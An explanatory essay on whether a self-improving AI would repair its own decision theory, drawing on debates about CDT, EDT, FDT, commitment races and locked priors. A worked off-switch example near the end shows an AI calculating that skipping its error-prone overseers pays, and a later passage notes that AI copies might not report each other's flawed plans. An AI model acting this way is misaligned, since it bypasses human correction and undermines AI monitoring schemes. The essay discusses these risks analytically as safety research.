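Researchers moved Kimi K2.6 towards CDT with 70 steps of training, but a more capable AI might examine its decision rule and change it on its own. Eli Tyre, who writes about AI risk, raised this hopeful possibility in a question about the early years of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), then called the Singularity Institute. Its researchers imagined a "seed AI" that would improve itself repeatedly until it became superintelligent. They expected many of its original parts to be flawed, and thought the AI would find and replace them. Tyre asked why the AI's decision theory should be an exception. If people can work out that some rules invite exploitation or prevent cooperation with distant superintelligences, a seed AI could work this out too and switch to a better rule.

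Soares and Fallenstein raise the same objection to their own research. They agree that an intelligent system would generally have a reason to improve how it decides, and that a CDT agent able to modify itself would fix much of its bad behaviour. But the agent has to judge each change by its current rule, so it will fix only what is a fault under that rule.

### What a causal decision theorist turns itself into

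Suppose a CDT agent learns that someone is about to copy it and make it play a prisoner's dilemma against the copy. If both cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 1. If the agent rewrites itself beforehand to cooperate with its copy, the copy will cooperate too. The rewrite causes a payoff of 2 instead of 1, so CDT recommends it.

If the agent can rewrite itself only after it has been copied, it declines to. Its choice can no longer affect the copy, so both defect and each gets 1. The agent's goals are the same as they were before the copying, but its choice now has fewer effects.

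Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends that an agent able to rewrite itself bind itself permanently to the policy that looks best by causal standards at the time of the rewrite. Yudkowsky calls the resulting rule Son-of-CDT. It does well in Newcomb-like problems that begin after the rewrite and badly in those that began before it.

For example, suppose an AI rewrites itself on Monday and faces Newcomb's problem twice on Friday, against two predictors that are each right 99% of the time. One predictor made its forecast on Tuesday, after examining the rewritten AI. The AI takes one box from this predictor, because on Monday it could still influence the forecast, and it wins $990,000 on average. The other predictor made its forecast on Sunday from the old code, and foresaw the rewrite. The AI takes both boxes from this one and wins $11,000 on average. It doesn't regard the difference as a fault,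 because the Sunday forecast was already fixed on Monday, so planning to take both boxes looked $1,000 better than planning to take one.

Distance has the same effect as time. A CDT agent won't rewrite itself to cooperate with twins so far away that no signal could reach them, as one participant in the discussion of Tyre's question pointed out.

Soares and Fallenstein think the remaining weakness could be serious, because anyone with the agent's original source code can put it in a problem that began before the rewrite. To show this, they invented retro blackmail, a problem in which an AI declines to bind itself against a researcher who already has its code. If developers publish an AI's weights, anyone could be in that researcher's position.

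EDT is also unstable when an agent can modify itself, but an EDT agent would turn into something different. Facing the retro blackmailer, it would treat its decision to bind itself as evidence that the stolen copy would do the same, so it would bind itself and the researcher would leave it alone. It goes wrong when it has already observed the relevant facts. If it can see that both transparent boxes are full when it first considers rewriting itself, it has no reason to become an agent that leaves the $1,000 behind.

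### Yudkowsky and Cohen on the successor

In a 2018 Facebook discussion, Michael Cohen said he was more than 99% confident that a superintelligent AI with the right goals would secure humanity's future even if it began as a causal decision theorist. He trusted such an AI to hand power to a better successor. Cohen shared MIRI's views on almost everything else, but if he was right about this, MIRI could move people from decision theory to problems such as how to give an AI goals about the world outside it.

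Yudkowsky answered that the successor would inherit the weakness. In a $10 ultimatum game, a logical decision theorist can refuse every offer below $9.99 because it foresees that a CDT proposer will accept those terms. The CDT agent could build a successor that never offers so much, but it predicts that its opponent would go on refusing, since the opponent settled its policy by working out how the CDT agent reasons. A stubborn successor would then get nothing and a compliant one would get a cent, so the CDT agent builds a compliant one. The opponent foresaw this choice too, so its refusal policy still works.

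Cohen asked whether, before any dangerous rival existed, the AI could replace itself with a successor that couldn't be exploited. Yudkowsky said no, for the same reason. Soares and Fallenstein's account suggests that the successor would be safe if a rival built later based its policy on the successor itself, because the original AI could influence that policy through the successor's design. The successor would be exposed only if the rival based its policy on how the original AI reasoned.

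Cohen then asked which agents such a rival would count as descendants. Some people have been causal decision theorists, so a rival that punished everything built after the first of them would punish everyone, whatever their decision theory. If the rival offered fair terms to some kind of agent, the CDT agent would build that kind. Yudkowsky replied that Son-of-CDT is a particular algorithm that CDT agents would tend to build, and that a rival could exploit it as easily as CDT itself. Cohen was not convinced, because the best successor depends on which adversaries its maker expects, so it could be almost anything.

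A rival could avoid Cohen's dilemma by ignoring ancestry and holding out only when that is profitable. Stubbornness earns the rival $9.99 if the AI's maker would have responded to it by building a compliant successor, and nothing if the maker would have built one that insists on half regardless. This supports Yudkowsky, but the rival would need to know a good deal about how the successor came to exist.

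Linda Linsefors based another objection on this. The successor could hide its history, for instance by tricking the rival into thinking it had always followed a logical decision theory, or just by leaving the rival unsure. CDT can recommend this, since hiding evidence now causes rivals to know less later.

Suppose a responder thinks there is a probability s that the proposer is Son-of-CDT and will offer $9.99, and that any other proposer will offer only $5. Holding out for $9.99 earns the responder $9.99 × s on average, while accepting $5 earns $5 every time, so it should hold out only if s is above about 50%. The successor therefore only has to create enough doubt about its ancestry, without persuading the responder that it has a better one. But concealment won't work on a responder who already has the old code, and a responder might adopt a policy of refusing anyone who hides their past.

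Cohen also argued that a first AI with enough power would prevent anything capable of challenging it from ever being built. Even a less powerful AI would have to do this before anyone could say it had secured humanity's future, and after that, a better decision theory would bring no further gain. Cohen admitted that relying on this argument would concede a good deal about CDT itself.

The argument is strong when applied to rivals on Earth, but it doesn't cover simulators or civilisations the AI might meet later. A CDT agent can't deter them by resolving to refuse, even if it completely controls its own planet.

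Yudkowsky and Cohen were also closer on the practical question than their argument suggests. Yudkowsky thought that the first highly capable AI should have a limited job, such as preventing someone else's dangerous AI from destroying the world a few months later. A CDT agent might plausibly do that job if it considered only things near it in space, time and probability, was not superintelligent in every field, and could not freely modify itself. Yudkowsky thought CDT unsuitable for an AI without those limits, above all one meant to work out what humanity would want and bring it about. Designers would need to understand logical decision theory even to build the limited AI safely, so that they knew which kinds of thinking to restrict.

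### Are decision theories like values or like priors?

People who agree on every fact can still want different things, and few researchers expect intelligence alone to make all agents want the same things. Yudkowsky compares decision theories to goals in this respect. Several decision theories are fixed points, meaning that an agent that has one sees no reason to change it. A CDT agent that revised its own decision theory would adopt Son-of-CDT, not FDT, so an AI may never acquire the decision theory its makers want just by becoming more competent.

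One participant in the discussion of Tyre's question similarly thought that decision theory is probably more like values than like beliefs about the world, and that there is no reason to expect sufficiently intelligent agents to agree on one. Another thought this extremely unlikely, because greater intelligence should reliably lead agents to cooperate with copies of themselves. Supporters of the comparison with values agreed that CDT agents would rewrite themselves to cooperate with future copies, but pointed out that EDT agents would rewrite themselves into something else.

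The critic then offered priors as a better comparison. Suppose three people watch a coin that always lands heads. Before the first toss, one thinks there is a 50% chance that it has two heads, another thinks 1%, and the third is certain that it doesn't. After ten heads, the first should be 99.9% confident that it has two heads and the second 91%. The third will still be certain that it doesn't, even after a million more. Priors converge within classes, as the first two people's do, and decision theories might do the same. The critic guessed that all the minds anyone builds would fall into one class, but had little confidence in this and stressed that nobody had studied the question.

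Both sides thus accept that CDT and EDT agents end up with different decision theories, but they disagree about how much this matters. If the critic is right, an AI could reason its way to a better theory if its training was loose enough to leave it giving some weight to non-causal links. An AI that gave them no weight would see no reason to change, like the person who is certain about the coin. Evidence from current models is mixed. More capable models tend to move towards EDT, which looks like convergence, but they learned from much the same text, and a little training moved Kimi away from EDT.

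Even AIs that all settled on FDT might fail to coordinate. *FDT and the sacrificial volunteer's dilemma* (loops, 2026) describes 1,000 identical agents that can't communicate. Each can volunteer by paying $1. If at least one does, everyone who didn't volunteer gets $1 million, and volunteers get nothing. If the agents are deterministic and see exactly the same things, they all make the same choice. Each would lose $1 if they all volunteered, so none do, and nobody gets the $1 million.

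Now give each agent a number from 1 to 1,000. An FDT agent that chooses a whole policy before looking at its number can adopt one under which a single designated number volunteers. Before it knows its number, this is worth 0.999 × $1,000,000 − 0.001 × $1, or about $999,000. (If the agents had no numbers but could choose at random, the best they could do would be to volunteer 0.7% of the time, which is worth about $992,000.)

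The thousand policies that each designate one number are equally good, so the agents need the same way of breaking the tie. If agent 1 picks number 1,000, agent 1,000 picks number 1, and everyone else picks one of those two, nobody volunteers. FDT, at least as Yudkowsky and Soares set it out, has no rule for breaking such ties. A commenter doubted that a good decision theory needs one, since the agent could toss a coin.

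The example also shows why an agent may not convert to FDT late. An agent that already knows its number, and knows that the tie will go against it, would lose $1 by converting and could not cause itself any benefit. loops compares it to a CDT agent in the counterfactual mugging, which would be glad to become an agent that pays if it could do so before the coin lands, but not afterwards.

### No neutral test

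Agents correct beliefs about the world by comparing predictions with what happens. An AI that tried to check its decision theory this way would find that each theory has its own standard of success. In Death in Damascus, a causal decision theorist thinks that once the agent believes Death is in Damascus, its best response is to leave for Aleppo. In MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), Nate Soares objects that this is the best response only by CDT's standard. By FDT's standard, the agent should stay in Damascus and save the cost of the journey, because Death will be wherever it goes.

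The disagreement persists even when everyone knows everything that happened. *One David Lewis defects on another* (transhumanist_atom_understander, 2026) imagines two identical robots from rival gangs that both defect in a prisoner's dilemma. transhumanist_atom_understander would tell one of them that it made a mistake, because if it had cooperated, the other would have cooperated too. The robot, which reasons like the philosopher David Lewis, answers that the other would have defected regardless. Both sides know what each robot did and what sentence it got. They disagree only about what would have happened if the robot had cooperated, which nobody can observe.

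Causal decision theorists reject the idea of settling the question by asking which robots spend less time in prison, a test that favours cooperators. Schwarz holds that an agent can fare better because it is irrational. *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* defines decision theories as accounts of which choices are sensible, and treats which dispositions to build into an AI as a separate question. A commenter replied that this wins the argument by definition. Under this definition, an AI could believe that CDT is the correct theory of rational choice and still rewrite itself to follow something else, just as Parfit's father could rationally take a drug that made him act irrationally.

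Certain losses are the closest thing to a neutral test of an agent's decision theory, because the agent dislikes them by its own standards. The Dutch book that Oesterheld and Conitzer constructed gives a CDT agent a reason to change. But several changes would prevent the loss, including following a policy chosen in advance using CDT, and the test doesn't determine which change to make. An AI could fix every certain loss it knew of and still pay a blackmailer who had its old code.

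DiGiovanni explores what this means for a well-meaning AI through an invented dialogue. Two copies of a loyal and extremely capable AI consider cooperating with superintelligences in other universes. One copy estimates a 21.3% chance that a distant superintelligence with strange goals makes decisions the same way it does. It says it trusts the method behind this figure because the method has scored well for accuracy in many tests. The other copy objects that the method's principles define what counts as working, so their success can't justify them. The copies decide to consult an idealised version of their developers' old opinions, but then find that they don't know what "idealised" should mean.

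The accuracy scores are good evidence about questions that someone can eventually check. Nobody will ever check the 21.3%, so the copies must also assume that a method which works on checkable questions works on this one. DiGiovanni thinks the same problem affects beliefs about simulators, the choice of a prior and the choice of a decision theory. No objective test exists for these matters, and an AI's view of them helps define what a catastrophic mistake is.

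DiGiovanni concludes that people can't leave all thinking about such questions to future AIs. The first AIs that people defer to will already have some attitude towards them, and that attitude will influence what their successors conclude. An AI may excel at everything its makers can measure and have no wish to seize power, yet start from philosophical views that its makers would reject after careful thought. Competition between developers could also favour views for reasons unrelated to their merits. DiGiovanni leaves open how much work people need to do beforehand, and argues only for good starting attitudes, not a finished theory.

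### FDT's missing definition

An AI that did conclude that it ought to follow FDT would need to know exactly what FDT recommends. In *A cat-belling problem for FDT* (October 2026), jessicata argued that nobody can draw the map of logical links that FDT's formula requires. The title refers to the fable in which mice agree that someone should hang a bell on the cat, then find that nobody can do it.

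The trouble comes from supposing something mathematically impossible. jessicata uses the term "computational logical counterfactual" for claims about what would be true if a program returned an output that it does not return, or finished when it actually runs forever. Whether a program returns a given output is a mathematical fact, so supposing otherwise leads to a contradiction. In ordinary logic a contradiction implies everything, which makes every such claim true.

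In the comic story *How to prove a counterfactual in space pizza court* (2026), a robot that guarantees the shortest route takes an hour to deliver a pizza. The customer sues, using a map to argue that another route would have taken 15 minutes. The robot replies that this route would have taken six hours. If the robot is deterministic, it was logically impossible for it to take the other route, so logic alone supports the customer's claim and the robot's equally well.

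An agent that chose by such claims could justify any choice to itself. If it proved that it was going to take $5 instead of $10, it could also prove that taking the $10 would end in disaster, and it could take the $5 for that reason. FDT needs some way to pick out the sensible claims.

Yudkowsky and Soares consider the difficulty purely technical, but jessicata thinks it is also philosophical, and further argues that the question is not well posed because computational logical counterfactuals don't exist. If so, FDT is not a definite theory that an AI could adopt. The argument addresses the formula in Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, not related proposals such as updateless decision theory and a version of EDT that treats logical facts as uncertain.

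One possible reply is that researchers can still solve the problem of logical counterfactuals. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* describes it as mostly settled apart from some mathematics, though its author had not worked out a detailed theory. *Operationalizing FDT* tries to define what it means to set a logical fact to a value it doesn't have, starting from the Parfit's hitchhiker problem.

Another reply is to do without the missing piece, as *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* does. It ignores logical counterfactuals and doesn't try to define in general when two algorithms are the same. Soares and Levinstein likewise say that the classic problems don't require a full theory, although a complete statement of FDT would need an account of both logical counterfactuals and similarity between algorithms. A theory that works on textbook cases is useful for teaching, but it offers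 less protection to an AI that meets a rival whose code only partly resembles its own, because the right decision then depends on how much resemblance is enough.

Defenders of FDT also point out that its competitors rest on similar suppositions. If the laws of physics and the agent's circuits determine its action, then a causal decision theorist who asks "what if it had acted otherwise?" is also supposing something impossible. Soares and Fallenstein add that CDT treats the agent's action as a single event that can be changed on its own, but a real action arises from many transistors. For example, an agent that overheats when it computes too much can't easily separate its decision from the process of reaching it.

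EDT also has trouble with a deterministic agent that knows itself perfectly. Such an agent gives probability zero to every action it won't take, so probabilities conditional on those actions are undefined. Adding a little uncertainty can make things worse. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that is almost certain to take a bad option and would take the good one only if cosmic rays disrupted its circuits. When it considers the good option, it concludes that it must be damaged and would pay a large sum to be reset, so it takes the bad option.

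These problems weaken jessicata's argument as a reason to prefer CDT, but they do not help an AI trying to improve itself. Engineers already build useful approximations to CDT because people have a good account of how to learn causes from experiment, whereas there is no comparable account of how to learn logical links. Two AIs that each decided to follow FDT would have to work out their own accounts, which might differ.

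### Philosophy before a fixed theory

Wei Dai answered Tyre that an AI should not commit to any decision theory early on, because any theory people devise may have a flaw that others can exploit, or may lead the AI to bargain badly. Dai would rather use superhuman computing power to do philosophy, including searching for better decision theories, until that process leads to the conclusion that it's time to act on one. Dai found it strange that MIRI had not taken this approach with its seed AI.

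This resembles Tyre's hopeful view, except that Dai wants the AI to judge its theory by good philosophical reasoning instead of by that theory. A CDT agent that asks which change would cause the best results gets Son-of-CDT, while one that asks whether causation is what matters might get something else. Dai still regards bad philosophy as a serious risk, and most fears errors subtler than choosing CDT or its successor, such as simulating another agent for so long that the other agent gains a reason to commit to harsh terms.

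Yudkowsky had rejected this kind of plan in 2012. He argued that philosophical problems are hard because people don't know which procedure would produce the right answer, not because they lack the computing power to run a known one. If they had the procedure, they could probably find the answer themselves with little computation. He compared someone who wants an AI to settle such a question to someone who claims to have a program that will solve free will after a thousand years of processor time. The program's output might be correct, but its designers would have no grounds for thinking so.

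The objection is strongest against a machine that only prints an answer, and weaker against an AI that gives arguments people can follow, since people sometimes recognise a good argument that they could not have found. On whether anyone can build a reasoner that is good at philosophy without first knowing the answers, Dai has argued for something close to the reverse of Yudkowsky's position. Present models are still unreliable judges of philosophical arguments, which is not reassuring.

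The participant who compared decision theories to values made a more cautious proposal. Researchers sometimes try to make an AI "corrigible", meaning that it lets people correct its goals. They could also try to make it corrigible about decision theory, so that it avoids actions that depend on a theory people might reject after reflection, and helps people think through the question. The participant had no opinion on whether this would be easier than making an AI corrigible about values. It would at least stop an AI from making a distant bargain based on a disputed theory. But refusing to act can also depend on a disputed theory, for example when the AI is being blackmailed.

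Dai has described the original worry as a fear that an AI with the wrong decision theory might cause a catastrophe. Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, gives a different reason for its work on decision theory. The odd recommendations of CDT and EDT suggested that people misunderstood something basic about how good decisions work, and developers who didn't understand it would be partly guessing when they designed and repaired their systems. Bensinger writes that the main reason was never that someone might mistakenly build CDT into an AI.

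Another researcher explains the connection with a function $f$ that takes each action an AI could perform and returns a number for how good the world would be if the AI performed it. Choosing well means finding an action for which $f$ is large, which requires first specifying $f$. CDT, EDT and FDT each give a different $f$ because they interpret "if the AI performed it" differently.

On Bensinger's account, it would be fine for correct reasoning to arise during training without anyone writing the right theory into the AI, as long as the system ended up safe and its developers could still see the properties its safety depended on.

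## Which of these errors can be undone, and which cannot?

An AI may never correct its own decision theory, but some of its mistakes would be visible enough, and slow enough, for its makers to step in. Four questions help to separate those mistakes from the ones nobody can repair:

- Does the loss show up as a signal that the agent or its makers can notice?
- Can the agent stop once it wants to?
- Do others respond to what the agent used to be, perhaps because they hold an old copy of its code, instead of what it is now?
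- Does the error bind the agent's successors?

| Error | Does the loss show? | Can the agent stop? | Do others go by its past? | Are successors bound? | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losing bets to a predictor | Yes, after enough bets | Yes, by declining | Perhaps, but declining is still safe | No | Mostly |
| Paying a threat | Only the payment | Yes | Yes, until they learn of the change | No | Mostly, but changing is risky |
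| Refusing a threat that the threatener carries out | Yes, at once | Too late for that threat | Yes | No | Not if the harm is permanent |
| Capture by an imagined simulator | To outsiders, perhaps | Rarely without help | No | Yes, if it hands over power | Only before it acts |
| A locked prior | Yes, but the agent may ignore it | No | Yes | Yes | Only from outside |
| Clashing commitments | Only when they clash | Only with a delay or fallback | Yes | Often | No |
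| Spending on distant agents | No | Yes, unless committed | No | Only if committed | Future spending only |
| Failing to trade | No | It can start trading | Sometimes | Often | Only if the bargain is still open |

Several of these verdicts depend on a disputed view about what counts as a loss.

### Losses that show up in the accounts

The buyer who loses an average of $0.25 per box can spot the problem fairly soon. After about 110 purchases, the expected loss is $27, twice the typical variation from luck. If the seller is instead right only 51% of the time and offers a $2.02 prize, the expected loss takes about 39,000 purchases to reach twice the typical variation, and by then it is roughly $400.

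A CDT agent that notices its losses will keep buying, because the next box still looks like a good deal. Its makers can stop it by telling it to refuse such offers. An agent that refuses loses no money whatever the seller predicted, so she gains nothing from having an old copy of its code. The agent would repair itself less well, because the rewritten version that Soares and Fallenstein describe would still buy from a seller who made her prediction before the rewrite. Calling this an error depends little on disputed views, since in one version of the scheme the agent is certain to lose money it could have kept.

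The agent's accounts also record what it pays to threateners, but not the threats that a reputation for refusing would have prevented. The agent can decide to stop paying at any time, but the switch itself is dangerous. Suppose it loses 1 unit with each payment and 10 with each threat carried out, and five threateners have copies of its old code, which pays. If it switches before any of them learns of the change, it could lose 50 units instead of 5, and the new policy would have to prevent more than 45 later demands to be worthwhile. An agent that can first prove to them that it has changed avoids most of this loss. It is disputed whether the agent needed to change, since Schwarz thinks that paying is rational once the threat has arrived.

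### Losses that come all at once

If Bob refuses and Alice destroys his $10,000, he learns of the loss immediately but can't undo it. He could give in to the next threat, but only if he still has something to lose. FDT's supporters need not call his refusal a mistake, because refusing is the better policy against a sufficiently accurate threatener and Bob was unlucky. Schwarz would say that he threw away $9,000. A designer who wanted to avoid the dispute could let an AI refuse only those threats it could survive if they were carried out, but a threatener who knew about the limit would threaten something larger.

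If two AIs make clashing commitments and destroy the resource they were dividing, CDT, EDT and FDT all count that as worse than sharing it, though people dispute how likely very capable agents are to end up there. Once the commitments clash, the agents cannot stop, because they made their commitments binding on purpose, and each may have passed its commitment to a successor. Any remedy has to be in place before the clash, such as a delay in which they can withdraw or a fallback that replaces the fight. One suggestion is that an agent that punished another by mistake could afterwards pay compensation and supply costly proof that it had repaired its reasoning. That might end a cycle of retaliation, but it would not restore what the agents had destroyed.

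### Errors that give the agent no reason to stop

An AI that obeys a simulator it has only imagined may not take a missing reward as evidence against its belief. Its makers don't share its strange prior, so if it reports its reasons honestly, they can notice that something is wrong before it does harm. They lose this advantage once the AI has handed power to a system that serves simulators. Whether obeying the simulator is a mistake also depends on how an agent should count possible copies of itself, and under some ways of counting it is a reasonable bet.

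A locked prior is harder to correct. The agent that pays Omega every week knows how the coin landed and sees that it is losing money, but its rule is to choose as if it didn't know. It also builds successors that share its prior, because a successor with a different one would usually do worse, judged by the old prior. Other agents may not solve the problem by settling on the same view. Soto, in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, has read no convincing argument that most superintelligences would converge on beliefs, or notions of fairness, that let them coordinate.

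People outside the AI can still change its decision theory while they control its training. In *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, further training made Kimi K2.6 more likely to name CDT as the correct theory. A current model's leanings are therefore far from fixed, although later training could just as easily undo a good correction. An error becomes locked in when the AI itself decides which changes to accept. Someone who thinks rationality means following the plan that looked best at the start would deny that anything had gone wrong, but the AI's makers would probably disagree if they had chosen its prior badly.

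An AI that helps distant agents can stop at any time unless it has committed itself, but only an argument could persuade it to stop, because it will never see what those agents did. How fast it gives therefore matters a great deal. In the earlier example, an AI that gave away 30% of its resources on a mistaken estimate lost about a quarter of what it had. If it had given 1% a year and found the mistake after five years, it would have lost about 4%. A causal decision theorist would call all of this giving a waste, while someone who accepts EDT might think that refusing to give was the worse error.

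A missed trade leaves no trace, since the bargain never happens. An agent that changes its decision rule later may still ignore the links to other agents' reasoning that mattered most. Suppose a woman rewrites her decision rule on her 20th birthday as causal decision theory (CDT) recommends, and later has to coordinate her vote with childhood friends. She considers the ways they came to think alike in the summer after her birthday but ignores the years they spent growing up together, even if those years did far more to make their reasoning similar. Her friends may also have formed their expectations of her before she changed. A strict causal decision theorist would answer that she lost nothing, because her vote never influenced theirs.

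### Asking people first

The simplest precaution is for an AI to ask its overseers before it does anything irreversible. A model called the off-switch game shows why it might want to. Suppose an AI is considering a binding promise. It thinks there is a 60% chance its overseers would value the promise at 10 and a 40% chance they would value it at −20. Making the promise without asking has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and dropping the idea is worth 0. If the overseers know what they want and approve only good promises, asking is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6.

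The advantage of asking can disappear if the overseers make mistakes. Suppose they are wrong 30% of the time and the AI is 90% confident that the promise is good. Promising at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. Asking is worth 0.9 × 0.7 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.3 × 20 = 5.7, so the AI would rather not ask. The model also depends on the AI updating on the answer in the ordinary way, which an updateless agent might not do.

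In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022), Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni ask how AIs that sincerely try to do what their overseers want could still start a conflict that the overseers would have rejected on reflection at the time they deployed the AIs. For this to happen, an AI must either lack some skill needed for cooperation or misunderstand what its overseers want from a bargain, and asking them must fail to catch the mistake.

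Asking the overseers might fail for several reasons. People may already have locked in a design that cannot solve the problems that lead to conflict, such as hidden information or an inability to make credible promises of peace. The AI may have unintentionally distorted its overseers' preferences, so that their approval no longer reflects what they would have wanted at the start. Or a catastrophe may leave the overseers unable to intervene when the AI acts on a misunderstanding.

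A rival can also set a deadline too short for an AI to consult its overseers. Even if there is time, the overseers may have no answer to give. They could at least try to estimate how bad a particular war would be, but the AI might also need to know how they would want to reason about an unfamiliar bargaining problem. If they have never thought about that, they will have to work it out during a conflict, when other people's AIs may be trying to persuade them.

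An AI's misjudgment and its overseers' failure to catch it are likely to happen together. If an AI had a 20% chance of misjudging a bargain, and the overseers it asked had an independent 10% chance of missing the mistake, the combined risk would be 2%. But a fast, confusing dispute makes the AI more likely to misjudge and its overseers less able to help, so the actual risk could be closer to 20%. Asking is still worthwhile for gifts to distant agents or offers from strangers, which can usually wait for an answer, but it offers the least protection in a race to commit.

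The Center on Long-Term Risk proposes a manual for overseers on training AIs to avoid failures of cooperation. The manual might include instructions for preventing some kinds of reasoning altogether, such as reasoning about distant superintelligences.

### Waiting and keeping the job small

AIs could also postpone binding commitments until they, or the people responsible for them, understand the subject better. The delay has to cover decision rules as well as particular promises. Kokotajlo points out in *The Commitment Races problem* that agents choosing purely by consequences have strong incentives to become updateless as soon as possible, and that doing so is like making many commitments at once. The Center on Long-Term Risk likewise treats a decision to follow updateless decision theory from now on as a commitment.

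Waiting works well against locking in a prior and against hasty gifts, because it doesn't require anyone else to wait. It works poorly if a rival goes ahead, and rivals have more reason to rush if they know an AI is waiting. To prevent this, AIs would need a way to check that others were waiting, or rules that restrict everyone. One researcher favours "paternalistic" limits on some kinds of binding commitments that AI would otherwise make possible, and sees the ability to lock in a poor view as one of the largest dangers remaining after AI alignment.

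Yudkowsky's proposal to give the first highly capable AI a limited job prevents several errors. An AI that considers only things nearby in space, time and probability will not sink ships for a simulator or send gifts to another universe. He compares the designers to a programmer choosing between two methods of sorting a list. He would trust a programmer who understood the more complicated method and picked the simpler one because it was easier to debug. He would have less confidence in one who picked it because it was the best they could understand. Similarly, designers who restrict an AI should understand at least one theory more advanced than the one they build in.

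The limits protect less against other AIs nearby. Yudkowsky's example of a limited job is stopping someone else's dangerous AI, and an AI doing that job could come into conflict with a capable rival. The rival might threaten it or race to commit before it does, even if the limited AI never thought about distant galaxies.

### Leaving the decision theory open

One proposal is that an AI should avoid actions that depend on a decision theory people might reject. This works when doing nothing is a safe default. The AI can decline to buy a box from the seller or to help agents in another universe, and at worst it misses a gain. It can also ignore the letter about termites, since only EDT recommends paying.

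The proposal gives no guidance on an ordinary threat, because doing nothing amounts to refusing the demand. Following it can also mean losing a good bargain that will soon expire.

Paul Christiano suggests a more flexible approach in Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*. Designers would define how good each action is as the verdict they would reach on it after an idealised process of reflection. They would not have to define how good each possible world is and then decide what it means for a world to follow from an action. The reflection would settle the questions about decision theory along the way. Until then, an AI that was uncertain of the verdict could act sensibly in light of its uncertainty.

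The process would have to understand an action's consequences to judge it. Christiano replies that the process needs to be only as wise as the AI, because consequences the AI cannot anticipate could not guide its choice. He accepts that capable AIs may not work by scoring each possible action and picking the best. He considers this the best reason to study decision theory now, but thinks the case for doing so is weaker and subtler than people often assume.

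An AI that hasn't settled on a decision theory still has to choose how to respond to a threat. If it pays whenever it has more than 50% confidence in theories that recommend paying, its confidence levels are in effect its decision theory, and a threatener who can read them knows whether to make the threat. DiGiovanni's dialogue between two AI copies also showed how hard it is to say what "idealised" reflection means. Christiano's method protects designers from writing the wrong theory into an AI, and so from one route to a locked prior, but it offers much less help against an adversary who threatens the AI before it has settled on a theory.

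### What waiting costs

Some decisions can be delayed with almost no loss. One researcher has guessed that each year's delay in settling space would lose about a billionth of the future's value. At that rate, an AI that thought for a thousand years before trading with other universes would lose about a millionth, whereas it could lose a quarter of its resources through a bad estimate.

Protective commitments can be more urgent. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that a surrogate goal arguably works only if the agent adopts it before making any other bargaining commitments. Safe Pareto improvements might also be harder to agree on once one side has moved, so an AI could lose the option by moving second. A conflict could also break out before anyone has set up a way to soften it. The center therefore worries that training AIs to avoid rash commitments could backfire by making them delay useful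 ones too long. It plans to correct only clear mistakes in reasoning, not to change how AIs bargain in general.

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, makes a similar case about agreements between governments or people in *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* The paper's classic example is insurance, which nobody can buy for a house that lightning has already struck. Two major powers that do not know which of them will end up ahead could each prefer a guaranteed share to a gamble on everything.

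The gain from a deal shrinks as the outcome becomes clearer. Suppose one of two powers will end up with all 100 units of some resource, and each needs four times as much to be twice as satisfied. If their chances are equal, the gamble is worth 25 guaranteed units to each, so a deal leaves 50 units to divide as gain. Once one power has a 90% chance of winning, it will want at least 81 units and the other at least 1, which leaves 18. At 99%, the gain is about 2 units, and when the winner is known it is zero.

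Early deals also let people commit to enormous terms before they are wise enough to judge them. Forethought would require proof that the parties understand the deal, cap the share of future resources they can stake, and void deals that were clearly mistaken when they were made. Voiding is the hardest rule to get right, because letting the loser escape would destroy the deal's value. A judge therefore has to distinguish a foolish bargain from a reasonable one that turned out badly, and an open-minded agent faces the same difficulty when a rival tries to make it reconsider. A reader of the proposal added that powerful parties have often broken such deals. The cap is probably the safest safeguard, since it limits the loss without requiring anyone to judge the deal correctly.

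### Do these dangers matter next to an AI takeover?

Tyre, who asked why an AI would not repair its own decision theory, thought that extortion by distant agents and commitment races were exotic dangers, and that stopping AI systems from seizing power was a much higher priority. Tyre argued that an AI able to modify itself might well solve these problems before anyone extorted it. If people lose control of AI, how well it bargains may hardly matter to them, and if they keep control, they can have aligned AIs work on the problem. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni accept part of this argument. They expect aligned assistants to do much of the research drastically faster than people can now, and would leave that work to the assistants.

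They also list work that might need to be done early. People may lock in bad commitments before capable assistants exist, and skill at other problems may not carry over to commitment races, where the opponent adapts. The Center on Long-Term Risk adds that attitudes to decision theory do not correct themselves, so later AIs' willingness to make peace could depend on the views of earlier ones.

Some of the work might help even if alignment fails. Suppose developers train two AIs side by side and keep whichever scores higher. Each gains as much from lowering the other's score as from raising its own, so the training could produce AIs that want to harm their rivals, whatever else they want. Developers can remove that pressure by not grading AIs against each other, even if they don't know exactly what goals the AIs will acquire. This could prevent conflicts with outcomes worse than extinction.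 The argument assumes that the AIs have not yet learned to behave well only to pass training.

Another reply is that decision theory bears on takeover itself. An AI that follows EDT may avoid pointing out flaws in a plan by another instance of itself, which would weaken safety schemes in which AIs police one another. One researcher says that decision theory comes up in almost every conversation about AI strategy, and that assuming all AIs reason like CDT agents leads to very wrong predictions about how copies would coordinate. A sceptic answered that this requires only basic facts about how agents with different theories behave, not a new theory for extreme cases. The researcher replied that even clever people dispute those basic facts, but also doubted that thinking harder about decision theory would soon produce a breakthrough.

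How much work a danger deserves depends on how much that work would reduce it, as well as on the danger's size. Suppose a takeover has a 10% chance of happening and one more researcher would cut that risk by one part in 100,000, while a disastrous clash of commitments has a 0.1% chance and one more researcher would cut that by one part in 1,000. Either researcher would then lower the chance of disaster by one in a million. Nobody has measured any of these figures, and Tyre's ranking would stand if an extra researcher made little difference to commitment races. But a few precautions need hardly any researchers, such as the exception that would let an AI adopt a surrogate goal when it cannot reach a human.
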